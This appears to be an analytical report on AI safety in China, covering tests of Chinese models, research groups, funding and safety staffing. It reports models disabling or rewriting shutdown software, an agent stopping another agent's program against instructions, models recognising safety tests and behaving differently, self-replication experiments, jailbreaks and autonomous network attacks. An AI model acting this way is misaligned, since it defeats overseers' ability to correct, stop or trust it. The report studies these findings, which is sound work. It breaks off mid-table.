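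These results don't support Just Security's claim that safeguards on Chinese models are "consistently weak". They also make CAISI more credible. The Commerce Department had used the DeepSeek report to promote American AI, but a body that only wanted to discredit Chinese models would have had little reason to report that GLM-5.2 was never hijacked.

In a smaller test, Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, tried a well-known, three-year-old jailbreak. It worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Developers have had plenty of time to train against this jailbreak, so DeepSeek's failure is more informative than the other two companies' success.

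### Downloaded models and hosted services

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers instead of using Zhipu's service. It added no filters, to match what people get when they host the model themselves. It accessed the American models through cloud services, and their filters were on during the safeguard tests.

This is a fair way to compare what a criminal could get from each model, but a less fair way to compare how well the companies train their models to refuse, because the American scores combine the model's refusals with the work of separate classifiers. In DeepSeek's own tests, for example, R1 did much better with the company's risk-control system than without it. A closer comparison would test Chinese and American open models under the same conditions. CAISI's 2025 report included one American open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, but the American models CAISI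 named for the safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 were all closed.

Few testers have tried the same Chinese model both on its developer's own service and on another company's servers. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's filtered service with a copy of the weights hosted elsewhere. But Moonshot's version reasoned before answering, while the other had reasoning switched off, so any difference between the two could come from the filter, the reasoning or both.

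Closed models with filters also fail sometimes. The American security company Gray Swan measures how likely an attacker is to get help with chemical weapons in a single attempt. In November 2026, the chance was 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. If every attempt had the same independent chance, someone who tried 20 times would succeed at least once about 25 percent of the time with Astra and 69 percent of the time with Gemini. In practice, the developer may notice and close the account, which can't happen when the attacker is running a downloaded model.

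### Kimi K3's hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had tested Chinese models before, but Kimi K3 was the first to get a separate assessment from it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, before Moonshot's own deadline for publishing the weights, so the testers probably used a hosted version. They said the way K3 was hosted had limited them to a small selection of tests.

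One of these was the set of Chrome flaws that CAISI had used to test GLM-5.2. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 24 percent. The best American models achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 achieved it on none. GLM-5.2's score was almost three points higher than in CAISI's report two weeks earlier, so small differences on this benchmark don't mean much.

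In the other main test, the model had to attack a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached (of 32) |
|---|---|
| Most capable American models | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |

K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if it were told to and given initial access. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. A company with a competent security team would be harder to attack, though many small companies don't have one.

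The American models were tested with their outer filters switched off, and K3 was well behind them in ability. With the filters on, an ordinary customer of an American company would not get the same help from its best model as the testers did, whereas anyone who downloaded K3 at the end of July got the ability that the testers measured.

UK AISI has also estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The gap was larger on the simulated network, where V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the best models at hacking even then. Chinese open models may therefore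 be better at single steps than at carrying out a long attack.

These figures go out of date quickly. Less than a month after the K3 assessment, Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 had scored 54.4 percent on the same set of Chrome flaws. Zhipu's setup may have differed from the governments', but even a much lower score would have put GLM-5.3 ahead of K3.

### CAICT's risk grades

The state think tank CAICT has tested models from some of the same companies and was also critical. In July 2025 it graded 15 open models on how safely they handled programming tasks. Nine were from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI.

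| CAICT's grade | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

CAICT examined both accidental faults, such as bad code, and deliberate misuse. People without expert knowledge got working attack code from the models in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could have caused real harm without any changes. AI Safety in China reported that the models refused fewer than 40 percent of requests that used more advanced jailbreaks. The models resisted 53.7 percent of requests to turn existing code into something malicious.

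CAICT, a Chinese government body, had no obvious reason to make Chinese models look bad, so its results are a useful check on those from American tests. Both sets of results show that misuse of programming ability was a real weakness in 2025. But CAICT tested no American models in this group, so its grades don't establish whether Chinese models were worse. It also kept most of its results anonymous, which makes it hard for businesses to avoid the weaker models and spares their developers embarrassment. In another test, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, which CAICT also did not name, produced harmful content three times as often when someone tried to provoke it.

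These programming tests also led Jeffrey Ding of ChinAI to correct his earlier view that CAICT's benchmark had narrowed largely to hallucinations.

CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July 2026, after which it planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. The tests covered programming models, AI agents, smartphones with AI features and the platforms on which companies develop models. Companies that expect a bad result can choose not to register, so the certificates may give too favourable a picture of the industry. Chinese authorities also began building a state-led benchmark that summer to deal with problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

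CAICT has noted that Chinese safety tests mostly check whether models comply with Chinese laws, policies and values, while foreign tests pay more attention to frontier risks. In its 2025 report, it gave loss of control medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger very severe but unlikely in the near term.

### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, started its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in 2025 to track the severe risks that most Chinese tests leave out. The first report assessed models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks.

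For each danger, the platform gives a model a capability score and a safety score. The capability score comes from tests of relevant knowledge and skill, such as finding errors in laboratory procedures. The safety score comes from tests of refusals, resistance to jailbreaks and, for loss of control, honesty. The risk index reflects both scores, so the models of most concern are those with high capability scores and low safety scores.

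A simplified formula shows how the index can rise even when safeguards improve. Concordia AI's own weighting may differ:

Risk = capability × (1 − safety ÷ 100)

Suppose last year's model scored 40 for capability and 50 for safety, giving it a risk of 20. This year's model scores 70 for safety, but its capability has doubled to 80, so its risk rises to 24.

Concordia AI's summary, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, reports that the highest risk index on record rose in all four areas over the year before the first report, by 17 percent for chemical risks, 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks and 50 percent for loss of control. These figures track the worst model at each point, so they don't show how the average model changed.

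Trends differed among the Chinese companies. The risk indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical risks, while Tencent's Hunyuan became much riskier in biology. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models stayed low-risk throughout and were the only families that consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks. xAI's Grok, an American model, had the worst trend for loss of control.

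Many developers had weak protection against biological misuse. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15 percent of all the models refused more than 80 percent of them, and 35 percent refused less than 20 percent. Open and closed models had similar safety scores overall, and biology was the only area where open models did notably worse. That fits CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 answered more biology questions than its closed American rivals.

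By the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Developers can work on misuse by collecting harmful requests and training the model to refuse them. It is harder to write examples that teach a model not to deceive its developers, and customers are less likely to complain if that training is missing.

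In August Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a second version of the platform in July, so some of the increase could come from changes in how it tests or scores models, although models' hacking ability did grow very quickly over the same period.

### Tests of shutdown and oversight

In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published the results of 34 tests for loss of control in an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The tests covered whether an agent would exceed its instructions, evade human oversight or manipulate people. Fangcun used DeepSeek's public service and took no money or free computing from the company, AsiaOne reported.

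The model did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones about blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software 39 percent of the time. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 percent. A business that builds an agent on the model can therefore reduce the problem with one sentence of instructions, but the 39 percent figure is more relevant to users who don't know they need to add it.

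The model did not always follow explicit instructions. During another long task, it stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, although Fangcun had told it not to interfere with that agent. Fangcun's researchers thought the model's drive to finish a job could override its caution. DeepSeek had described similar behaviour in its own training runs.

V4.1 Flash often appeared to recognise that it was being tested. Some other Chinese models, like Western ones, also recognise safety tests and behave differently in them. According to The Next Web, Neo Research found rates of 60 percent for Kimi K2.6, 39 percent for GLM-5.1, 17 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and nearly 80 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

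## How is safety research divided between universities, state laboratories and companies?

University groups probably write most of China's published research on frontier safety, and one state laboratory in Shanghai contributes to about a tenth of it. Output is growing quickly. Concordia AI counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The count comes from the 2026 edition of Concordia AI's report on AI safety in China, which it has published since 2023.

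### What the count includes

Concordia AI looks for papers and preprints to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. An earlier edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), explains that it accepts only work on large models or on AI models for science. This leaves out many safety papers on smaller models, including much of the Chinese work on interpretability.

| Period | Papers per month |
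|---|---|
| Seven months of 2023 | About 6 (average) |
| Following six months, to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 (average) |
| June 2025 | About 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

Output nearly quadrupled in two years, but the exact rate of growth is uncertain because the last two figures are for single months and researchers often rush to finish papers before conference deadlines. AI research overall was growing too, so safety's share of it may not have increased.

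Concordia AI identifies the groups behind the papers from the last two or three names on each one, where supervisors usually appear. In 2024 it called a group "key" if one of its researchers held such a place on at least three papers in about a year, and it found 11 such groups. The 2026 edition lists 28, of which 20 (71 percent) are at universities. If the rule is still the same, some of the increase comes from growth in the number of papers, because more researchers will reach three. The universities' share of papers could be higher or lower than 71 percent, since one key group may have written three papers and another thirty.

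The method also favours universities. When a professor supervises a student who is working at a company, the professor is usually the last author, so the paper counts for the professor's group. A company report signed by the "Kimi Team" names no supervisor who could be counted in this way.

Even so, the 2024 list contained very little company research in China. It included ByteDance's Responsible AI team, but researchers based in the United States had done the relevant work. It also included Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company.

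### The university groups

Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University works mainly on alignment. Its best-known dataset, BeaverTails (2023), contains about 334,000 question-answer pairs labelled for safety and about 362,000 comparisons between answers. Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. If they had only chosen the "better" answer, the training data wouldn't have shown whether the other answer was rejected for being useless or for being dangerous.

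The group used these separate judgements in a method called Safe RLHF. One network scores an answer's helpfulness, R, and another scores its harm, C, with positive numbers for harmful answers. Leaving out a scaling factor, training tries to maximise:

R − λC

The training process scores each answer as its helpfulness minus λ times its harm score. It raises λ while the model's answers are too harmful on average, and lowers it once their average harm is within a set limit. Suppose a dangerous answer has a helpfulness of 3 and a harm score of 2, while a cautious one has a helpfulness of 1 and a harm score of −1. The dangerous answer scores higher when λ is 0.5 (2 against 1.5), but the cautious one scores higher when λ is 2 (3 against −1). Because λ adjusts during training, developers don't have to guess the right penalty for harm in advance, whereas Alibaba had to when it trained a small Qwen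 model with fixed penalties.

After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful answers from a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53 percent to 2.5 percent on the group's own test questions. The starting model had almost no safety training, so it had a lot of room to improve. A later paper from the same group, which won a best-paper award at a leading language-processing conference in 2025, found that models tend to move back towards their pre-training behaviour when someone trains them further, and that larger models do so more strongly. This is a serious problem for companies that publish their weights.

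At Tsinghua University, Huang Minlie's Conversational AI group writes many of the country's safety tests. SafetyBench (2023) has 11,435 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. They are easy to mark, but a model can pick the safe option from a list and still behave badly when it has to act. The group's Agent-SafetyBench (2024) therefore tests models on 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments, where an agent might, for example, handle someone's files or accounts. None of the 16 models tested scored above 60 percent. Another Tsinghua group studies attacks on models that read images, partly with RealAI, a security company spun out of the university.

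Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published the most widely reported Chinese experiments on loss of control. In December 2024 they gave software tools to two open models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, and told each to make a working copy of itself on the same computer. Meta's model succeeded in five of ten attempts and Alibaba's in nine. In a follow-up, 11 of 32 models succeeded, including one with only 14 billion parameters.

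The Fudan researchers described this as crossing a "red line", which is true in a narrow sense. But copying files and starting a program is an ordinary task for a coding agent, and the models had both the files and an instruction to use them. An AI system that escaped its developer's control would also have to obtain its own weights, find another computer and avoid discovery. The experiments are better evidence that self-copying is technically easy than that any model is inclined to do it.

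The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body with more than a hundred institutes, contributes mainly through Zeng Yi at its Institute of Automation. Zeng also heads a separate safety institute in Beijing. In 2025 his researchers published PandaGuard, a system that tests 19 jailbreak methods and 12 defences on 49 models. No defence was best on every measure. Which answers counted as harmful also depended on the judge, so two groups could run the same test on the same model and report different results if they used different judges.

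The state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has been important for bringing scientists together as well as for testing. In March 2024 it helped convene a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists, who agreed on red lines that included AI copying or improving itself without human approval. Fudan's experiments began later that year.

Smaller centres cover some of the remaining topics. Tianjin University's OpenEval tests for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness", and researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China worked with Microsoft to study the misuse of AI in chemistry.

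### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own models and runs OpenCompass, a widely used testing platform. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the laboratory's main purpose is to support China's AI industry, and safety is not its stated focus. But it has produced the country's most detailed public framework for frontier risks and one of the country's largest experiments in safety training.

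The laboratory issued its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. Under the framework, a developer should identify risks, set thresholds, analyse and evaluate the model, reduce the risks, and assign people to oversee the process. Each danger has a yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. Below the yellow line, in the green zone, a developer can release a model with routine precautions. Between the lines it needs stronger safeguards and permission from senior staff, and above the red line it should stop.

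The researchers judge each threat by where people will use the model, who or what might cause harm, and the abilities needed to cause it. For example, a model that knows a lot of virology is more dangerous if anyone can download it than if it runs inside one hospital.

At the same time, the laboratory published its evaluation of about 20 Chinese and Western models.

| Risk | Result, July 2025 |
|---|---|
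| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| AI research without human control | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Researchers could not rule out yellow for most models |

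No model crossed a red line, but the laboratory set the lines itself, so this result depends on where it put them. Kimi K3's attack on a simulated company network a year later made the finding on cyberattacks outdated. The laboratory published an updated evaluation in February 2026. Its additions include tests of agents whose behaviour changes as they collect memories and tools.

Its training experiment, SafeWork-R1, tested whether a model could become safer and more capable together. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, calls this aim the "AI-45° Law", because a line at 45 degrees on a graph of safety against capability would represent equal progress in both. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open Alibaba model that handles text and images, and trained it in four stages:

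1. They fine-tuned it on examples of long, careful reasoning.
2. They used reinforcement learning on general tasks, then on general, safety and ethical tasks together.
3. They trained it to reason more briefly, since long reasoning can give harmful content more places to appear.
4. They trained it to look up outside information and to match its confidence to the evidence.

Separate models called verifiers, one each for safety, values and knowledge, supplied much of the reward. The knowledge verifier penalised correct answers that the model had only guessed, to discourage bluffing.

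The researchers reported that SafeWork-R1's average score on safety tests was about 46 percent higher than the original Qwen model's, with no loss of general ability. It also scored higher than GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 on those tests. Some of the questions combine a harmless sentence and a harmless picture into a dangerous request, such as asking for a new pose in a photo taken at the edge of a cliff. The laboratory chose the tests itself. They measure whether a model notices danger and responds sensibly, but provide little evidence about whether it would deceive its developers.

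The training method published in SafeWork-R1 is still valuable because the researchers applied it to a fairly large model and repeated it on others. No company is known to have trained a flagship model this way.

### The bodies that connect them

In February 2025 several of these institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at an AI summit in Paris. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that it mainly represented China abroad and advised the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it showed no sign of testing models itself.

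The association's members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, which remain separate institutions. Because the association is a network, the government does not have to choose one of them as the official safety institute. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and its leading figures include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. The most unusual member is an industrial research centre under MIIT with little record in AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent the "development" in the association's name.

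The association has some contact with companies. AI Frontiers reports that the industry's safety commitments were reissued under the association's auspices in July 2025. But the association has no testers of its own, so it can't check whether the companies keep those commitments. Its exact relationship with the government remains unclear.

Research has a more direct route into regulation through TC260's AI safety working group, which Zhou Bowen chairs. The four vice-chairs that AI Safety in China lists come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre that evaluates information security. None comes from a company or a university. If Shanghai's yellow and red lines ever become technical standards, this group is the most likely to set them.

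Companies have been more active in writing standards for practical tests. In 2024 Ant Group employees were the main writers of an international standard for testing the security of language models, and a companion standard on generative AI included five tests for "excessive agency", where a system does more than it should.

### Who pays?

Salaries and grants at universities and state laboratories pay for most of the published safety research, and in practice the government funds most of those institutions. In 2023, Yao, Xue and other scientists called for developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. Nobody can tell how far China is from that share, because no published figures separate safety from the rest of these institutions' AI spending.

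In an October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino wrote that independent safety researchers had "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to apply for. Companies that sell safety services can earn an income, but they have little reason to study a danger that no customer will pay to prevent.

Charity does not appear to have filled the funding gap. EconoTimes cites an estimate that Chinese social organisations and Red Cross bodies received donations worth 151 billion yuan in 2023. About 14.6 billion yuan of this went to scientific research across all fields. More than three-quarters of all donations came from businesses, so researchers seeking donations to investigate powerful companies would often have to ask companies for the money.

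Foreign donors, who have supported much of the independent safety research in the West, face legal obstacles in China. A foreign non-profit must register an office there or work through a Chinese partner, and money for a temporary project has to pass through the partner's bank account. This makes small grants to individuals difficult. Corvino's description is plausible, but it is one observer's judgement, and we don't know how much money independent groups receive.

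### How research reaches companies

Joint papers are the most visible link between universities and companies. Researchers at Peking University and Tencent's WeChat AI team studied hidden triggers that make shopping and tool-using agents misbehave. ByteDance's reinforcement-learning method DAPO came from a laboratory that the company runs with Tsinghua University. In such projects, the university can use the company's computers and engineers, while the company learns the results early and can steer the work towards problems it cares about.

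Students carry knowledge between universities and companies, but they don't always work on safety when they join a company. Shao Zhihong interned at DeepSeek while a doctoral student in Huang's group at Tsinghua, one of China's main safety-testing groups. During the internship, Shao was lead author on the paper that introduced GRPO, a method that companies use chiefly to make models more capable. Zhipu grew out of another Tsinghua laboratory.

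Open datasets from universities can reach every company at once. Alibaba, for example, used BeaverTails to test Qwen3Guard. But BeaverTails has a non-commercial licence, so companies can study it more easily than they can build it into a product. Companies also seldom disclose when they train on public datasets, which makes the universities' influence hard to trace.

Testing contracts are newer. In November 2026 Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, a safety assessment that DeepSeek had commissioned. According to the report, the two sides agreed on the payment in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI designed the tests, which covered cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control.

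The report's findings are too mixed for it to look like an advertisement. The model was less capable of causing severe harm than the best open and closed models, and safer than its predecessor from April. But when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to its replies, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points on a 100-point scale. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. In relevant cases, the model rewrote scripts meant to shut it down 40 percent of the time without guardrails and 12 percent of the time with them.

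Paid testing creates a conflict of interest, because the company chooses whom to hire and the tester has reason to hope for another contract. Publishing the contract's terms makes that conflict easier to judge. Hiring outside testers may be the quickest way for a small company like DeepSeek, which has no known safety department, to obtain skills it lacks. However, if the "0813" in the model's name refers to August 13, the results became public more than three months after that version was ready.

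### What researchers can't study from outside

Even under contract, Concordia AI used only DeepSeek's API, so it could observe the model's behaviour but not how it had been trained. This mattered for the shutdown tests, because the model often appeared to detect that it was being tested. Training records might show whether DeepSeek had used similar exercises. If it had, the model may have learned how to behave in that kind of test without becoming safer elsewhere. Without those records, the testers could only advise caution about the results.

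Researchers who download a model's weights can also examine its internal activity, remove its refusals to measure what it knows, and retrain it, as Shanghai AI Laboratory did with Qwen. But the published weights don't include the training data, the rewards or the earlier versions, so a researcher who finds that a model deceives people can't trace which part of the training caused this. Researchers could find out for a small model by rerunning the training with one change, but no university has the computing power to do that for a model the size of Kimi K3.

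Outsiders also can't study a model that a company uses internally but hasn't released, and they may lose some of the access they have now. SafeWork-R1 was possible because Alibaba had published the weights of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and Fudan ran one of its first self-replication tests on another open Qwen model. Neither group could repeat its work on the closed Qwen4-Max.

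## How many people work on safety at these companies?

No Chinese AI developer publishes a full count of its safety staff. Officials may know more, since CAICT asked signatories of the December 2024 pledge about their safety teams. Outsiders who know how many technical staff a company has can roughly estimate the number by guessing what share of them work on safety. The number depends heavily on which jobs count as safety work.

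### Who counts as safety staff?

Safety staff fall into three rings, from the most specialised work to the most routine.

- **Frontier safety researchers** test models for dangerous capabilities, study deception and loss of control, and look for ways to oversee models that act on their own.
- **Safety engineers** train models to refuse harmful requests, build guardrail models and monitoring systems, and attack the company's own chatbots to find weaknesses.
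- **Content and compliance staff** write test questions, mark answers, check annotators' work and prepare filings for the regulator.

Many people do more than one of these jobs. An engineer who trains a model to refuse questions about both Tiananmen and nerve agents is working on both content safety and frontier safety. The usual solution is to count full-time equivalents, so someone who spends one day a week on safety counts as one-fifth of a full-time employee.

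Social network moderators don't belong in any category of AI safety staff. ByteDance and Google both own huge video platforms and need many people to review what users post. Counting those reviewers would make both companies' AI safety teams look far larger than they are, because most of the reviewers don't work on language models.

### Job postings

*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, is the largest public study of such postings. It examined openings at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba as of June 23, 2026.

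The study doesn't report how many of the 1,604 job postings were for safety roles. It compares the six companies' hiring in eight areas, including coding agents, robotics and wearable devices, but not safety. The study was mainly about products, computing power and business strategy, so this omission isn't evidence that the companies weren't hiring for safety. There appears to be no public count of safety postings for any of the six.

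Anyone with the job postings could make such a count, but they would have to read the duties in each posting and assign the job to a ring. A keyword search would not be enough, because *anquan* (安全) would also return jobs protecting the company's servers, and *duiqi* (对齐), the Chinese word for alignment, would also return jobs matching images to captions.

Even a careful count of job postings would measure openings, not staff. In a similar study of American companies and Google DeepMind, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) point out that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet. A single posting may also lead to one hire, ten hires or none. An existing team may have no postings. When the newsletter article *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* examined OpenAI's openings,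 the company had an alignment team but wasn't publicly hiring for it.

DeepSeek also had only 47 postings in June, so one safety job more or less would change its safety share by about two percentage points. Counts of safety postings can also miss people hired through general recruitment. Campus postings made up nearly 20 percent of the Chinese companies' open engineering roles, and a graduate who joins through a general programme may end up on a safety team.

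Jobs that are hard to fill also stay online longer. If safety posts take twice as long to fill as other posts, a one-day snapshot will overstate safety hiring relative to other hiring by a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* (2026) lists a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings, which researchers could use to correct for this, but the Chinese data come from a single day.

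### Names on papers and model reports

Author lists have an advantage over job postings because they name people who have already done the work. To count a company's safety staff this way, a researcher would list the authors credited with safety work in its recent model reports and safety papers, then remove duplicates and university partners.

Safety staff at the start-ups are difficult to count from model reports, which rarely credit anyone with safety work. DeepSeek's report on V3 would give a count of zero, which is clearly too low because the company had a twenty-person group writing safety test cases. However, those twenty people may not have worked on safety full time, and their work was probably closer to content safety than to frontier safety.

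Alibaba's papers on guardrail models name their authors, so counting the names could give a minimum number of safety engineers. The count would leave out anyone whose work is confidential, which probably includes many of those who handle political content. It could also include an intern who helped for a month.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counts papers instead of people for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Counting papers avoids some of these problems, but it gives a paper by two people the same weight as one by fifty.

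### What the companies disclose

Zhipu and MiniMax have had to disclose more than the other start-ups because they sought listings on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Zhipu's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under its registered name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, reports 1,094 permanent employees at the end of 2025 but gives no figure for how many worked on safety.

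Even Zhipu's total headcount is a little uncertain. Its first *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026) breaks down staff by age, sex, education and region, and each breakdown adds up to 937. A footnote gives the total as 1,094 without explaining the difference. The report also lists 445 departures during the year and a turnover rate of 28.64 percent, which would imply an average staff of about 1,550.

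The same report gives more detail about the kinds of safety work Zhipu does. An ethics committee reviews models before development and again before launch. A "Blue Team" attacks the company's systems to test their defences. Annotators' work goes through two levels of review, and people recheck some of the content that automated filters have screened. Zhipu also keeps a database of more than 500,000 sensitive terms, 50 times the minimum in the national standard.

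Zhipu gives no staff numbers for any of this work, and some of the people involved probably have other main jobs. In 2025 it held three training sessions on data security and privacy, two of them for the employees who link its business units to its security committee. Total attendance across the three was 32. But Zhipu also says it monitors public opinion around the clock. If people rather than software do this, staffing one desk for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time employees. Outside contractors who label data or review content would not be counted among the 1,094 permanent staff.

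Zhipu's accounts don't show how many people work on safety either. Its average employee cost about 1.25 million yuan in 2025, including share awards. A safety team of 30 at that average would have cost about 37 million yuan, or 1.2 percent of the company's research and development spending. A team that size could double without visibly changing the published figures.

MiniMax is much smaller. Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reports that it had 385 employees in September 2025, nearly 74 percent of them (about 285 people) in research and development. Bu, Pomfret and Wu's *MiniMax passes Hong Kong stock exchange listing hearing, document shows* gives a similar figure of around 300. Even if MiniMax is strongly committed to safety, its research team can't be as large as those at the largest American companies.

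Companies only occasionally announce staff numbers. AsiaOne reported that ByteDance advertised ten posts in its new safety department, but the company has not said how many people moved there from other teams. Any figure also goes out of date quickly. DeepSeek hopes to at least double the size of every department, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026).

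### A worked estimate for Zhipu

The simplest estimate assumes that a company's postings have the same mix of jobs as its existing staff:

Safety staff ≈ technical staff × (safety postings ÷ technical postings)

Zhipu's prospectus listed 74 percent of its employees as working in research and development, according to Zhitong Finance's *Smart Spectrum Report* (2025). Applying that share to 1,094 employees gives about 810 technical staff. The share dates from before the end of 2025, so it may be slightly off.

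The share of Zhipu's job postings that are for safety work isn't public, so the calculation uses Anthropic's share instead. *What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026), an analysis of 3,156 postings at 25 companies, classed 18 of Anthropic's openings in May 2026 as safety and alignment. Its percentages imply that Anthropic had about 433 openings. Excluding sales, finance and legal jobs leaves about 235, of which the 18 safety openings make up 7.7 percent.

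At that rate, Zhipu would have about 62 frontier safety researchers and safety engineers. But the result changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Assumption about Zhipu | Safety share of technical staff | Safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| Advertises safety jobs at Anthropic's rate | 7.7% | 62 |
| Advertises them at a fifth of that rate | 1.5% | 12 |
| Anthropic's rate, and the same number again transfer from other teams | 14.2% | 115 |
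| Anthropic's rate, and one in 20 other technical jobs is really a safety job | 12.3% | 99 |
| Anthropic's rate, but each safety posting brings one hire and each other posting brings three | 2.7% | 22 |

Job postings don't count safety staff who transfer from other teams, as ByteDance's first safety staff did. They also miss people whose job titles don't mention safety, which matters most at start-ups, where one engineer may do several jobs. Postings will overstate the size of a company's safety team if it writes a separate advertisement for each safety specialist but uses one general advertisement to hire several researchers.

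Combining the two lowest assumptions, a fifth of Anthropic's rate and three hires for every other posting, gives only about four people. That seems too low, given the safeguards and cybersecurity tests Zhipu prepared before releasing GLM-5.3's weights. People who normally work on capabilities may have done some of that work, but four specialists would still be very few.

Zhipu therefore probably has about 10 to 100 safety staff, not counting content and compliance staff. The lower half is more likely because Zhipu has no known safety department, while Anthropic has made safety central to its public identity. China's content rules raise the number somewhat by creating steady work for safety engineers. They don't do the same for frontier safety researchers, and Zhipu could have fewer than ten of these researchers.

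Scaling the same range to MiniMax's 285 technical staff gives roughly 4 to 35 people. The method works less well for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, because most of their engineers work on shopping, games, advertising and other products. Applying it to them would require a count of the staff who build their AI models.

### Counts of Western safety teams

Counts of Western safety teams are easier to find, but they differ widely. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson estimated how many people worked on safety at four leading companies and wrote that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight (Olson 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*).

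Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, gives a total of about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three, which would leave about 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. Mentat points out that the count doesn't define a safety role. Soon after the column appeared, OpenAI was reported to be planning to nearly double its total staff in 2026, so its safety share may have changed since.

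A narrower estimate from the year before, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, gave much lower numbers: 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 604 worldwide. It was meant to cover teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and the size of some teams was estimated from their research agendas and publications. OpenAI's safety staff may have grown between the two estimates, but most of the difference between 15 and 200 probably comes from who was counted as safety staff.

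Job postings show the same problem. In July 2026, Axios' *Help wanted* described Anthropic's search for people to prevent catastrophic misuse of its models. AInauten's summary of the story, also titled *Help wanted*, puts the number of openings at 32. The job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, lists 39 openings at Anthropic under a broader heading.

| Count of Anthropic's openings | Jobs included | Number |
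|---|---|---|
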